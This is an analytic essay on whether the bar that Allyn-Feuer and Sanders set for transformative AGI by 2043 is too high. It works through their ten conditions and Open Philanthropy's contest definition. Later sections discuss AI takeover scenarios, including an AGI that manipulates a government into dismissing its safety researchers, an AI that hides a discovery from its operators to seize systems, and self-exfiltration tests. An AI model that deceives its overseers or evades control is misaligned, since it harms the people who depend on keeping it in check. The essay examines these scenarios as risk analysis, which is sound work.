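# Is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' bar for transformative AGI set too high?

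## What the essay requires of AI by 2043

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can handle the whole range of tasks people can, rather than one task such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Forecasters often disagree about when it will arrive because they have different events in mind. A machine that did a lawyer's work for $10,000 an hour would be remarkable, but it would put few lawyers out of a job, so predicting when it will exist is different from predicting when lawyers will be laid off.

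In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders forecast something much closer to the layoffs. They put the chance of what they call "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. Critics replied that this forecast was about the wrong question, because AI could endanger humanity or transform the economy well before it met all of the paper's conditions. This report calls those conditions, taken together, "the bar".

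When the essay came out, Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI product at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics. Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics, had advised semiconductor companies, and had placed highly in several forecasting competitions. The essay does not represent OpenAI's views.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for the AI Worldviews Contest, which Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, ran to find arguments that might change its views about AI. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on either of two questions. One was how likely humanity is to lose control of AGI and suffer an existential catastrophe, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070. Allyn-Feuer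 and Sanders answered the other, which was how likely someone is to develop AGI by January 1, 2043. The judges' own estimates for that question ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate of 0.4% was about 25 times lower than the lowest of these. The contest drew 135 submissions, and the essay was not among the six winners that Schukraft (2023) listed in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

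### What counts and what does not

Open Philanthropy used "AGI" to mean something like AI that developers can train "quickly and affordably" to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made this more concrete. By 2043, the systems must already be at work at scale, not just running in a laboratory. They must do nearly all valuable human tasks, including physical ones, with robot bodies for jobs that need hands. The equivalent of one human worker must cost no more than $25 an hour, including inference (running the trained model), any robot, and a share of the cost of training the model. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to be what the contest's wording meant, but some of their critics reject that reading.

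Many advances that would make front pages, such as automated driving, do not meet this standard. Neither does what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call expensive AGI, which matches or beats people but costs too much to run in place of most workers. An AI that outdid every living chemist at $1,000 an hour would fail, even though many drug companies would pay that much. Capable robots would also fail if they cost more than the low-wage workers they would replace. So would uneven AI, which is cheap and better than people at some tasks but fails at others. "Nearly all" is meant strictly, so even AI that could do half of human tasks would not be enough.

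The bar measures how much human labour AI has replaced, so an AI could hold a great deal of power and still fall below it. A reader suggested that robots hardly matter, since an AGI could hire or persuade people to do physical work. Sanders agreed that an AGI could have great influence that way, but thought it would be a little silly to call all work automated when the chief executive is an AGI and people still do all the other jobs.

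### The ten conditions

To estimate the probability of transformative AGI under this definition, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, given that the earlier ones happen. Multiplying the ten gives the chance that they all happen. The right-hand column below shows how the product shrinks with each condition.

| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
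|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Inference costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
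| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The 46% estimate for chip production assumes a world that already has the algorithms, the low running costs and the robots. Such a world would have strong reasons to build chip factories and power plants far faster than anyone does today. Sanders told a reader that an unconditional forecast would be much lower.

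Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also invited readers to put in their own numbers, and warned them that they would struggle to get above 10%. This is hard because ten probabilities have to average about 79% to multiply to 10%, which was the lowest figure on the judging panel. (The average here is the geometric mean, the right one for a product.) Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten probabilities average about 58%. To match the most optimistic judge, at 45%, the average would have to be about 92%.

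The first two conditions concern software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the first a probability of 60%, which Sanders explained as the chance that by 2043 someone has algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. Because the deadline is close, such algorithms would not be enough if the AI then took as long as a person to become good at a job, so they added a second condition about learning speed. Language models already process more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but Sanders worried about skills that can be learned only by acting in the world and waiting to see what happens, where feedback is slow, rare or expensive. Firms very rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever and well read the candidate, and self-driving cars have taken far longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. An AI might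 learn faster by practising in simulation, or by managing 1,000 companies at once and pooling what its copies learned. Sanders thought such shortcuts possible but not certain, so the second condition gets a probability of 40%.

The last five conditions are about interruptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders claimed only that a war or a depression might push transformative AGI past 2043, not that either would make it impossible. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042, in a world otherwise on course, at 40%, and the chance that war derails progress at 30%. Much of the concern is Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produced all of the most advanced AI chips when they wrote. Sanders reckoned that losing TSMC would delay progress by a handful of years, while designers reworked their chips for another manufacturer and new factories went up. For depressions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a risk of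 about 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over two decades, so their 5% chance of derailment implies that about half of such depressions would be enough to cause it. The five conditions together cut the estimate by a little over 60%, but the earlier conditions had already reduced it to 1.1%.

The remaining three requirements, which concern cost, robots, and the production of chips and power, are on the list because of where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the bar. Someone who wanted to know only when an AI would first match human intelligence would have to assume that somebody could afford to run it, but not that it cost less than an ordinary wage, and could leave out robots and the worldwide expansion of chip and power production. The probabilities of the three requirements multiply to about 4%.

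The case for listing robots separately is that a human-level mind would not make today's robot bodies good enough for most jobs. As evidence, Sanders noted that many people around the world would gladly operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone employs them to do it. These workers would give robots generally intelligent controllers at almost no cost, so if robots lacked only intelligence, remote-controlled ones ought to be common. Slow connections or clumsy controls could also explain why they aren't, but the evidence suggests that cheap intelligence would not automate physical work by itself.

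The list includes chips and power because of the words "at scale". A single AI worker at $25 an hour would meet the price condition, but replacing most of the world's workers takes enough hardware and electricity to run all the replacements. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were confident that this hardware would still be semiconductor transistors, made in very expensive factories, because they saw almost no chance that a new kind of computing would take over by 2043.

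### The $25 test

Running cost has the lowest probability of the ten, at 16%, and the reasoning behind it begins with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, the standard measure of computing speed. They took a dollar an hour to buy about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS. At the lower brain estimate, an hour of brain-sized computation therefore costs

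10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = $250,000.

To bring the hourly cost down from $250,000 to $25, computing has to become 10,000 times cheaper for the same work, through better chips, better algorithms or both. At 10²¹ FLOPS, the hour costs $2.5 million and the required gain is 100,000-fold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spoke of five or six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because the $25 also has to cover the robot and a share of the training cost, which leaves less for inference.

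Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPS for early AGIs, given by Sanders, rather than assuming that an AGI needs exactly as much computation as a brain. At the low end, the same division gives $25 an hour, so at the hardware prices they started from, computing alone would use up the whole allowance. At the high end, an hour would cost $25 billion. The 16% is a weighted average across this range, and it depends heavily on how much weight the low end gets.

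By Sanders' account, the final answer depends less on the brain estimate than one might expect. Lowering the estimate by a factor of ten to a hundred would raise the probability of meeting the cost condition from 16% to between 26% and 36%, and would change the later conditions little. The final probability would rise from 0.4% to between about 0.65% and 0.9%. Critics dispute the brain estimate on technical grounds and the multiplying of many steps on statistical grounds, but both disputes are separate from whether the bar is in the right place.

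### Later dates and lower bars

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought transformative AGI much more likely later in the century, putting its chance at 41% by 2100. They made no forecast for the years between 2043 and 2100, but when a reader asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3%, "without much thought". That is more than seven times their estimate for 2043. Sanders pictured the chance of success over time as roughly an S-curve, very low at first and then climbing steeply, with 2043 probably falling before the climb. An extra decade would allow time to build factories, make algorithms more efficient, gather training data from slow real-world experience and recover from occasional setbacks. Sanders felt that twenty years was very short for all of that, and forty much less so.

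Sanders called the odds of AGI below the bar by 2043 "much, much higher" than those of transformative AGI. He expected it to come quite some time before transformative AGI and to speed up work on everything else. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have forecast higher probabilities if the contest had defined AGI as AI as smart as humans, or as AI that more than doubled the size of the world economy, but they did not say how much higher. The closest figure they give is the 60% at the top of their table, which is their chance that by 2043 somebody has algorithms able to learn nearly any human task, whatever it costs to put them to work.

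## Whether the contest called for this bar

When readers objected to the bar, Sanders answered that the essay used the main definition Open Philanthropy had supplied. This defence has merit, because contest entrants should answer the question the organisers asked. Open Philanthropy asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost. Those tasks include nursing, plumbing and picking fruit, so the essay's demand for robots follows from the definition. Open Philanthropy also wanted AI that developers can train "quickly", which lends some support to the condition on learning speed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were open about the bar being high, and made it the first claim in the abstract of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which says the bar is higher than even "the unambiguous attainment of expensive superhuman AGI".

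Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued that the definition suited Open Philanthropy's purpose. They divided the ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent) into two kinds. In the first, an AI performs a single superhuman feat, such as designing a pathogen that kills nearly everyone. Such an AI could cost a million dollars an hour and be hopeless at everything else, since it would need to succeed only once. In the second, AI does ordinary tasks in enormous quantities. That AI would have to be cheap, because nobody will run a billion expensive workers, and versatile, because a narrow system could take over only a small part of what people do. Open Philanthropy included both low cost and wide range in its definition. Neither would matter if it feared a single feat, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders inferred that it was worried about ordinary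 work in bulk.

As a reading of one sentence, this is reasonable. It looks much weaker beside the sentences that follow.

### The rest of the footnote

The definition comes from a footnote to the contest's question and opens with the words "something like". Open Philanthropy went on to call AGI "a notoriously thorny concept to define precisely". It said its actual interest was "the potential existential threat posed by advanced AI systems", so it welcomed essays on "related concepts, such as transformative AI, human-level AI, or PASTA".

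None of these related concepts involves a wage. Transformative AI usually means AI whose effect is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, however it comes about. Human-level AI is defined by ability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, coined the term PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") for AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It might need laboratory robots, or people to run its experiments, but it would not have to replace waiters or hairdressers.

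The inclusion of PASTA, AI that does research, weakens the inference that Open Philanthropy had bulk work in mind. An organisation that feared only huge numbers of cheap, versatile AI workers would have had little reason to invite essays about it. Even if Open Philanthropy did have bulk work in mind, it would not follow that AI must be able to do "nearly all" tasks. A billion AI workers that could write software, trade shares and manage companies, but not cut hair, would still be doing ordinary work in bulk.

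The mention of cost and range may also have come from an earlier contest. Open Philanthropy called its contest the "spiritual successor" to a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had since closed. The Future Fund's rules described a world in which AI could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. AGI would count as developed if AI brought about a transformation as profound as the one in that world, "in economic terms or otherwise". Cheap labour showed how large the change had to be, but AI could meet the standard in some other way, and human extinction counted automatically.

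Open Philanthropy did not repeat those rules, but one reader of the essay thought its footnote came to much the same thing. On this reading, an AGI that caused human extinction, or severely threatened to, would qualify whatever it cost to run. That goes too far, because the contest's second question was how likely a catastrophe would be, given AGI. If causing a catastrophe were enough to make an AI count as AGI, the definition would already contain part of the answer. It would also cover odd cases, such as one raised in a discussion of the Future Fund's rules, in which a person uses AI to make a synthetic virus that wipes out humanity. The rules would apparently count this as the arrival of AGI, even if the AI was only a good tool for biologists.

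The strict bar has the opposite problem, since it can exclude the sort of event that the organisers said they were interested in. If an AI too expensive to meet the bar escaped human control and destroyed humanity in 2040, the answer to the first question would be that nobody had developed AGI. The second question would not cover the event because it assumes that somebody has.

Open Philanthropy seems to have offered a working definition and let entrants use another if it served the same purpose. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could rely on the first sentence of the footnote alone, but they didn't have to. The organisers themselves used the terms interchangeably. When Schukraft announced the winners in September 2023, he described the contest's goal as finding considerations that could affect views on "the timeline to transformative AI" and on the catastrophic risk that such systems could pose.

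The judging criteria also fit this reading. Open Philanthropy gave two-thirds of the weight to how much an essay changed a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how much of a threat it might be, and one-third to how well it clarified the concepts. Separating transformative AGI from expensive AGI and uneven AI does clarify the concepts. But learning that cheap robots were unlikely by 2043 would give a judge who feared an expensive AI little reason to worry less.

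### Developed or deployed

Even the first sentence of the footnote requires less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' bar. The contest's question was whether AGI "is developed" by January 1, 2043, and the definition concerns AI that "can" be trained to do the tasks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI already deployed at scale.

Suppose that in December 2042 a laboratory demonstrates a system that learns almost any job in a week and costs $20 an hour to run, including the robot, but there is only enough hardware for ten thousand copies. Someone has then developed AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost, in the ordinary sense of those words. But transformative AGI has not arrived by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' standard, because people are still doing almost all the work.

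Limited supply offers a partial defense of their standard. If millions of firms wanted one of the ten thousand copies, they would bid the price far above $20, and for most buyers the AI would no longer be as cheap as a person. But the definition mentions cost, and the system would still cost $20 to run.

Accounting for this difference would add only about one percentage point to the forecast. The massive growth in chips and power, which has a probability of 46%, is the condition that belongs most clearly to deployment. Without it, the product of the other nine rises from 0.4% to about 0.87%. The robot condition belongs partly to deployment, since it requires large numbers of robots as well as good designs. Dropping it entirely as well would bring the figure to about 1.4%. A reader who thinks Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were wrong about "can" therefore has a fair complaint about the wording, but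 still has to explain most of the gap between their forecast and the judges'.

### Why $25

Open Philanthropy wrote "roughly human cost" without naming a figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders settled on $25 an hour, the figure the Future Fund had used, and considered it generous because by their reckoning it was above the 90th percentile of human labour income. The percentile in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* comes from an online calculator by Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate part of their income. The calculator compares a household's income with incomes around the world, and the paper's link sets it to an American household with $100,000 a year, which is what two people would earn together if each worked 2,000 hours at $25 an hour.

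Household income is only a rough guide to what employers pay for an hour of work, which also includes taxes and benefits. Still, most of the world's workers clearly earn far less than $25 an hour, so for them the figure is generous, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders intended. It may even be too generous for their purposes, because they also ruled out robots that cost more than the low-wage workers they would replace, which is hard to reconcile with a limit higher than what nine in ten people earn.

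For well-paid work, the flat limit of $25 an hour is stricter than the contest's wording. That is an ordinary wage in the United States, where lawyers, surgeons and engineers cost several times as much. An AI lawyer at $60 an hour would undercut almost any American law firm, so it would do a valuable task at well below human cost but still fail the $25 test. A limit that varied with the pay for each job would have been closer to what Open Philanthropy wrote. It would have been easier to meet for surgery and harder for farm work in poor countries.

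Raising the limit above $25 an hour would not have raised the forecast much. Allowing ten times the price has about the same effect as needing a tenth of the computation. By Sanders' estimate of that effect, a limit of $250 an hour would raise the probability of the cost condition from 16% to about 26%, and the final figure to about 0.65%. At $2,500 an hour, which is more than almost anyone earns, the final figure would be about 0.9%. The cost condition is so demanding because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think early AGIs may need a great deal of computation.

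### How much a looser definition changes

Removing conditions changes the forecast far more than adjusting the price does. The reader who wanted to count any AGI that threatened extinction began this calculation. Such an AI need not be cheap or have robots, and without those two conditions Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own numbers multiply to about 4%. Also removing the condition that chips and power grow raises the result to 9%. The table extends the calculation to other readings, leaving the other probabilities unchanged.

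| Conditions left out | Product of the rest |
|---|---|
| None (the full bar) | 0.40% |
| Robots | 0.67% |
| Chips and power | 0.87% |
| Running cost and robots | 4.2% |
| Running cost, robots, and chips and power | 9.0% |
| All of these, and learning faster than humans | 23% |

The last row is the closest to human-level AI, one of the concepts Open Philanthropy welcomed. An AI would still be human-level if it took as long as a person to learn a trade or was very expensive to run. The 23% falls inside the judges' range of roughly 10% to 45%, so in principle Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could have kept their views about software, war and regulation, picked a different concept from the same footnote, and submitted a forecast that would not have startled any of the judges.

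Allyn-Feuer and Sanders never endorsed the 23% figure, which is only a rough guide. Each of their probabilities assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so removing a condition should change the later probabilities. The chances of derailment in particular should fall. Sanders explained that they were high partly because transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years could push it past the deadline. A less demanding kind of AI could arrive earlier, leaving time for its development to recover from a war or a depression. So 23% may well be too low.

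Not every definition that sounds looser is easier to meet. One forecaster defined transformative AGI as AGI that either raises world output or energy use to more than 130% of its previous yearly peak or leaves fewer than a billion biological humans alive. Sanders objected that the forecast was based on when there would be enough computing power to train an AGI, and left out the odds that training one would have any of these effects. He expected the first AGI to be very expensive and very uneven, and thought it might need years or decades of improvement before it could raise output that fast. An entrant who chose "transformative AI" from the footnote would also have had to estimate those odds.

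### What each side conceded

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not claim that their definition was the only sensible one. Sanders said that a more liberal definition would have raised the forecast. He told readers who thought robots unnecessary to set the probability of that condition to 100%, and pointed out that the result would still be below 1%. He also made clear that he did not mean the low number as reassurance. He and Allyn-Feuer expected AI to become "wildly more powerful" over the coming decades, thought the public "absolutely unprepared", and regarded AI safety as an important and neglected problem.

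Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where Sanders agreed that the "<1%" headline feels aggressive when the bar is so high. The term "transformative AGI" makes this worse because it is one letter away from "transformative AI". Someone who saw only the title could easily misread it as a forecast that AI has less than a 1% chance of mattering as much as the Industrial Revolution by 2043.

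The most detailed criticism came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI. He expected automated research to bring AGI much sooner, so he seldom thinks about when AGI will arrive, least of all under a definition he called "relatively extreme". He prefers to ask about transformative AI, or about AI with the same economic impact as a simulated human at a given price. He acknowledged that his disagreement might not be with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and that it was "kind of on OpenPhil for asking about it". He wrote that he would be making broadly the same arguments if the contest had asked when the world would produce 100,000 times as much electricity, so in some sense he must be the one missing the point. His arguments concern how much AI could speed up research and the economy before it can do every job, and they would be relevant to almost any forecast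 about technology in 2043.

Another critic also used the contest's definition, quoting it word for word, and called it a much higher bar than what people should be paying attention to. This critic thought they should focus on something closer to takeover ability, meaning whether AI systems could seize control from humanity, regardless of what they cost to run.

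## Whether AI could threaten humanity below the bar

The critic who wanted forecasters to watch AI's ability to take over wrote only one sentence about it and referred readers to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk. Kokotajlo had argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that AI could escape human control before it had much effect on the economy and while it was still very expensive.

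Kokotajlo cares most about what he calls the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be the day a dangerous system finishes training or goes into use, or it could come years earlier if weaker systems have already set events on a bad course. He thinks economic growth is a poor guide to when this will happen, though many forecasters expected it to give a warning because AI powerful enough to be dangerous ought to speed up growth first. Faster growth and a loss of control would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays, so there is little reason to expect them at the same time.

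He had two main reasons for thinking that the loss of control might come first. The first was that new abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems and get cheaper later. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to take over many people's jobs, which means costing less than they do. But a single AI might become the real power behind a political faction even if it cost $1 million a day. That is about $42,000 an hour, or nearly 1,700 times what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow. The second reason was that companies need years to design products, test them and build factories, while wars and political struggles can end sooner. Hernán Cortés, for example, took about two years to conquer Mexico.

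An AI might not have to conquer anything to threaten humanity. Kokotajlo imagined a government that takes over its country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AGI costing $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI is worse than people at recognising and handling objects, but better at science and at predicting human behaviour. It persuades the government that certain safeguards are enough, and that the researchers who disagree are hysterical. Nobody with power then opposes it, and the point of no return passes while the economy has hardly changed. This AI would cost 400 times the $25 limit, and its clumsiness alone would keep it from meeting the requirement to do nearly all human work.

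As a historical parallel, Kokotajlo also noted that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on the comparison, since other cases might support the opposite conclusion.

Kokotajlo tried to prove more than the objection to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' bar requires. He compared the loss of control with the start of faster growth, which could itself come long before AI did nearly all human work. He suggested that AI might have to automate 30% of human tasks to speed up growth, and found it plausible that AI would by then also have the abilities for at least one kind of takeover. AI that did half of human tasks would fall short of the bar, so even if faster growth came first, control could be lost well before transformative AGI arrived.

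Kokotajlo's case rests on scenarios, though, and he did not consider it conclusive. He thought the point of no return could also come years after growth sped up. He listed eight kinds of scenario in which it came earlier, added a ninth for those he had missed, and reasoned that having so many made it more likely that at least one would happen. Listing many routes to an event can make it look too likely, the reverse of the error that listing many conditions can cause. Several of Kokotajlo's routes need an AI whose goals conflict with people's and whose makers fail to notice or stop it, so if that is improbable, all of those routes are too.

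### How much the price matters

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own figures support Kokotajlo's point about price. At their lower estimate of the brain's computation and their starting hardware prices, an hour of brain-sized computation cost $250,000. Running an AI of that size continuously for a year would cost about $2.2 billion, which a large technology company or a government could afford.

But one AI with ordinary human abilities would be unlikely to take over anything, since almost no clever people ever seize a country. A takeover would require either an AI far more capable than any person at something that mattered, or many copies. At $250,000 an hour each, a thousand copies would cost $2.2 trillion a year, which no company could afford. At $2,500 an hour, they would cost about $22 billion a year, which some companies could afford. Price therefore still matters for a takeover that depends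 on many copies, but it could be a hundred times the bar's limit.

### What is left of the forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forecast rose to 9% without the conditions on cost, robots, and chips and power, and to 23% without the condition on learning speed as well. Dropping the robot condition alone gave a forecast of only 0.7%, so a critic who objects only to that condition would not change the forecast much.

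Whether 9% or 23% is the better starting point for takeover ability depends on how the AI would take over. Sanders' worry about learning speed was about skills that take slow and costly experience to acquire. Politics and war require many such skills, so an AI that needed to master them might have to meet the condition. The condition matters less for breaking into computers, because an AI can practise on software quickly and see immediately whether an attack worked.

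Both figures include a combined 62% chance that war or some other interruption derails progress. That chance should be lower for an AI that could arrive earlier. Halving it would raise the 9% to 17% and the 23% to 41%. The 60% for algorithms might rise too, since someone willing to spend billions on a single AI could use algorithms that would be far too expensive for replacing workers.

It is harder to tell whether other corrections would raise or lower the estimate. One reader argued that the 30% chance of derailment by war was too high, because it depended on Taiwan's dominance in chips, and Taiwan would matter less in a world with massively expanded chip production. Sanders called this a great criticism. But it doesn't apply to a lower bar, because an expensive AGI might arrive while Taiwan still made most advanced chips. The same reader preferred to leave regulation out when discussing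 AI risk, since the purpose is usually to tell people what will happen if they do nothing. Leaving it out raises the 23% to 32%.

Even a perfectly adjusted figure would be the chance that AGI exists, not the chance that AI could take over. A takeover might require less than AGI, since an AI could be superb at hacking and persuasion without being able to learn most jobs. It might also require more, because the AI would have to overcome people trying to stop it, who might have capable AI of their own. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not estimate either possibility. The recalculations show that most of the gap between 0.4% and the judges' forecasts comes from conditions a takeover might not require, but they don't estimate how likely a takeover is.

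The original list of conditions also allows for dangerous AI below the bar. The seventh condition is that delay caused by AI itself does not derail progress, for example when a "superintelligent but expensive" AGI warns people to slow down to avoid a catastrophe. In the forecast's arithmetic, such an event lowers the probability of transformative AGI by 2043. A takeover in 2040 that stopped companies from putting AI workers into every trade would lower it too. A low forecast of transformative AGI is therefore compatible with a high risk from AI.

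### People in place of robots

The reader who thought robots hardly mattered suggested that an AGI could advertise jobs on an online marketplace, or achieve its goals through persuasion and manipulation. Sanders replied that this would give an AGI great influence without automating the work. That is right if the question is how much labour AI has replaced, but an AGI's ability to take over depends on its influence, since it could get people to fight and build for it, as human rulers do.

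Sanders' reasons for doubting today's robots even support the reader's case. He pointed out that human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have excellent sensors. An AI that hired people would get these advantages without needing better robots.

If an AI with hostile aims relied on people, they could refuse, change their minds or go to the police. Someone might carry out a single errand without knowing what it was for, but a plan that used thousands of people would be hard to hide. The AI would also still need workers to keep power stations running, make chips and replace broken servers, so if it killed everyone before it had machines to do these jobs, it would soon shut down. This would deter an AI that needed to keep running to achieve its goals, though Kokotajlo noted that some AI systems might want a catastrophe for its own sake, or have a way to survive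 one and rebuild. Most others would have to wait for robots before causing human extinction, but could take control without them.

Sanders reported something similar from a study he took part in. He said most of the participants who were worried about AI expected it to need robotic supply chains, or control over people, before it killed humanity. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why and what might change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants in spring 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts, including Sanders. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended participants for the worried side.

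For eight weeks the two sides read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts changed little. The sceptics' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Since the researchers chose people who already disagreed, these medians are weak evidence of how common either view is.

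The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap between sceptics and worried participants. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median worried participant gave 32%.

Neither question measures AI's ability to take over. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction, or a collapse of at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left an AI ruling billions of people in a rich world would not count. One reader of the study guessed that the definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophic AI takeovers they expected.

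In a more relevant question, the researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045, only two years after the contest's deadline, and the sceptics' was 2450. Not everyone would have considered this shift a bad outcome, and the question did not specify how AI would gain its power.

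Both the sceptics and the worried participants put the chance at about 90% that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. All the worried participants would have become more worried if a forecasting question about AI and robotics had come out as "yes" by 2030. This fits Sanders' account, although progress in robotics could also have alarmed them as a sign that AI as a whole was advancing quickly.

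Sanders' account supports his position less than it seems to. If AI needs either robotic supply chains or control over people, it can do without robots, and an AI with enough control over people to use them in place of robots has already largely taken over. The worried participants he described could consistently think that AI would take over first, using human labour, and that robots would make people dispensable later.

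Of the questions about events before 2030, the one that did most to narrow the typical disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. Sceptics who thought theoretical arguments weak were willing to change their minds after a demonstration of this ability. The question did not mention robots or wages, and AI could have the ability while far below the bar.

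### Persuasion, hacking and codebreaking

Experiments on persuasion bear on whether AI could get people to act for it. Earlier experiments had shown that a conversation with an AI, tailored to what the person believed, could substantially and durably lower belief in conspiracy theories, which psychologists had long thought evidence hardly affects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) extended the result to people who thought they were talking to a human. But AI may not need to pass as human to persuade people. In the debates described in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), participants who faced the AI recognised it about three times out of four. People who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who thought it was human. This is only a correlation, though, and they may have decided that an opponent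 who had persuaded them was probably a machine.

Still, changing someone's opinion in conversation is much easier than persuading them to hand over a ministry or an army. Officials have advisers, rivals and a lot to lose, and an AI trying to control them would have to maintain that control for months or years while others tried to end it.

Hacking doesn't require a body or low running costs, so AI could become good at it while falling far short of the bar. But when criminals use AI to break into computers, the criminals choose the targets and want the proceeds, so these attacks are better evidence about AI misuse than about AI seizing power for itself.

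Suppose an expensive AI achieved a single superhuman feat by finding a serious weakness in the cryptography that keeps messages and payments secret on the internet. It would need no robots to do this, and the work would be worth far more than $25 an hour. The discovery would be strong evidence that AI can acquire strategically important abilities before it can replace most workers. It would be much weaker evidence that AI could take over, because the AI's makers might learn of the weakness in time to get it repaired. To seize power this way, an AI would have to hide its discovery from the people running it, break into systems important enough to give it lasting control, and hold them while governments and companies fought to get them back.

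## Whether AI could transform the economy below the bar

Christiano's main objection to the bar was that AI could transform the economy without meeting it. He thought some of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' low probabilities made more sense as claims that in 2043 there would still be some task AI could not do. He could accept that, but he didn't think it mattered much, because the transformation could happen anyway and would then lead to AGI.

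To show why a list of missing abilities is a poor guide to AI's economic impact, he imagined AI systems judging people by what they can't do. They would correctly notice that people are hopeless at some tasks AI does easily, but would be wrong to conclude that human economies must grow slowly. AI's impact depends on the combined effect of everything it can do. He thinks an uneven mix of abilities even brings large effects sooner, because AI and people who are good at different things can produce more together.

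### How research could supply the missing abilities

Christiano also expected AI to help remove its own limitations. People can do research and development after about 20 years of experience. He estimated that AI runs about ten times as fast as a person, and that most of the settings where it would practise hardware and software research could also run ten times faster. Even if an AI needed as much experience as a person, it could therefore get those 20 years of experience in two. It could then work on better algorithms, chips and robots.

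That estimate assumes no benefit from running many copies at once, but Christiano thought it extremely likely that 10,000 copies learning in parallel would cut the time by at least another factor of ten. For physical skills, he estimated that existing methods seemed to need about 10,000 consecutive rounds of practice, with a huge number of copies practising in each round. If a round lasts an hour, the training takes 10,000 hours, or a little over a year.

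He thought that if physical work proved extremely hard for AI, automated research would become the main route to AGI. AI would learn to do research first, and that research would produce machines that could do physical jobs like plumbing.

Sanders accepted nearly all of the argument about parallel learning, but expected contact with the real world to slow AI down considerably. Christiano's tenfold speed-up is plausible for research done inside a computer, but much less so for a robot hand that has to survive a year of washing dishes, because the only sure test takes a year. Sanders suggested their biggest disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed.

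### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

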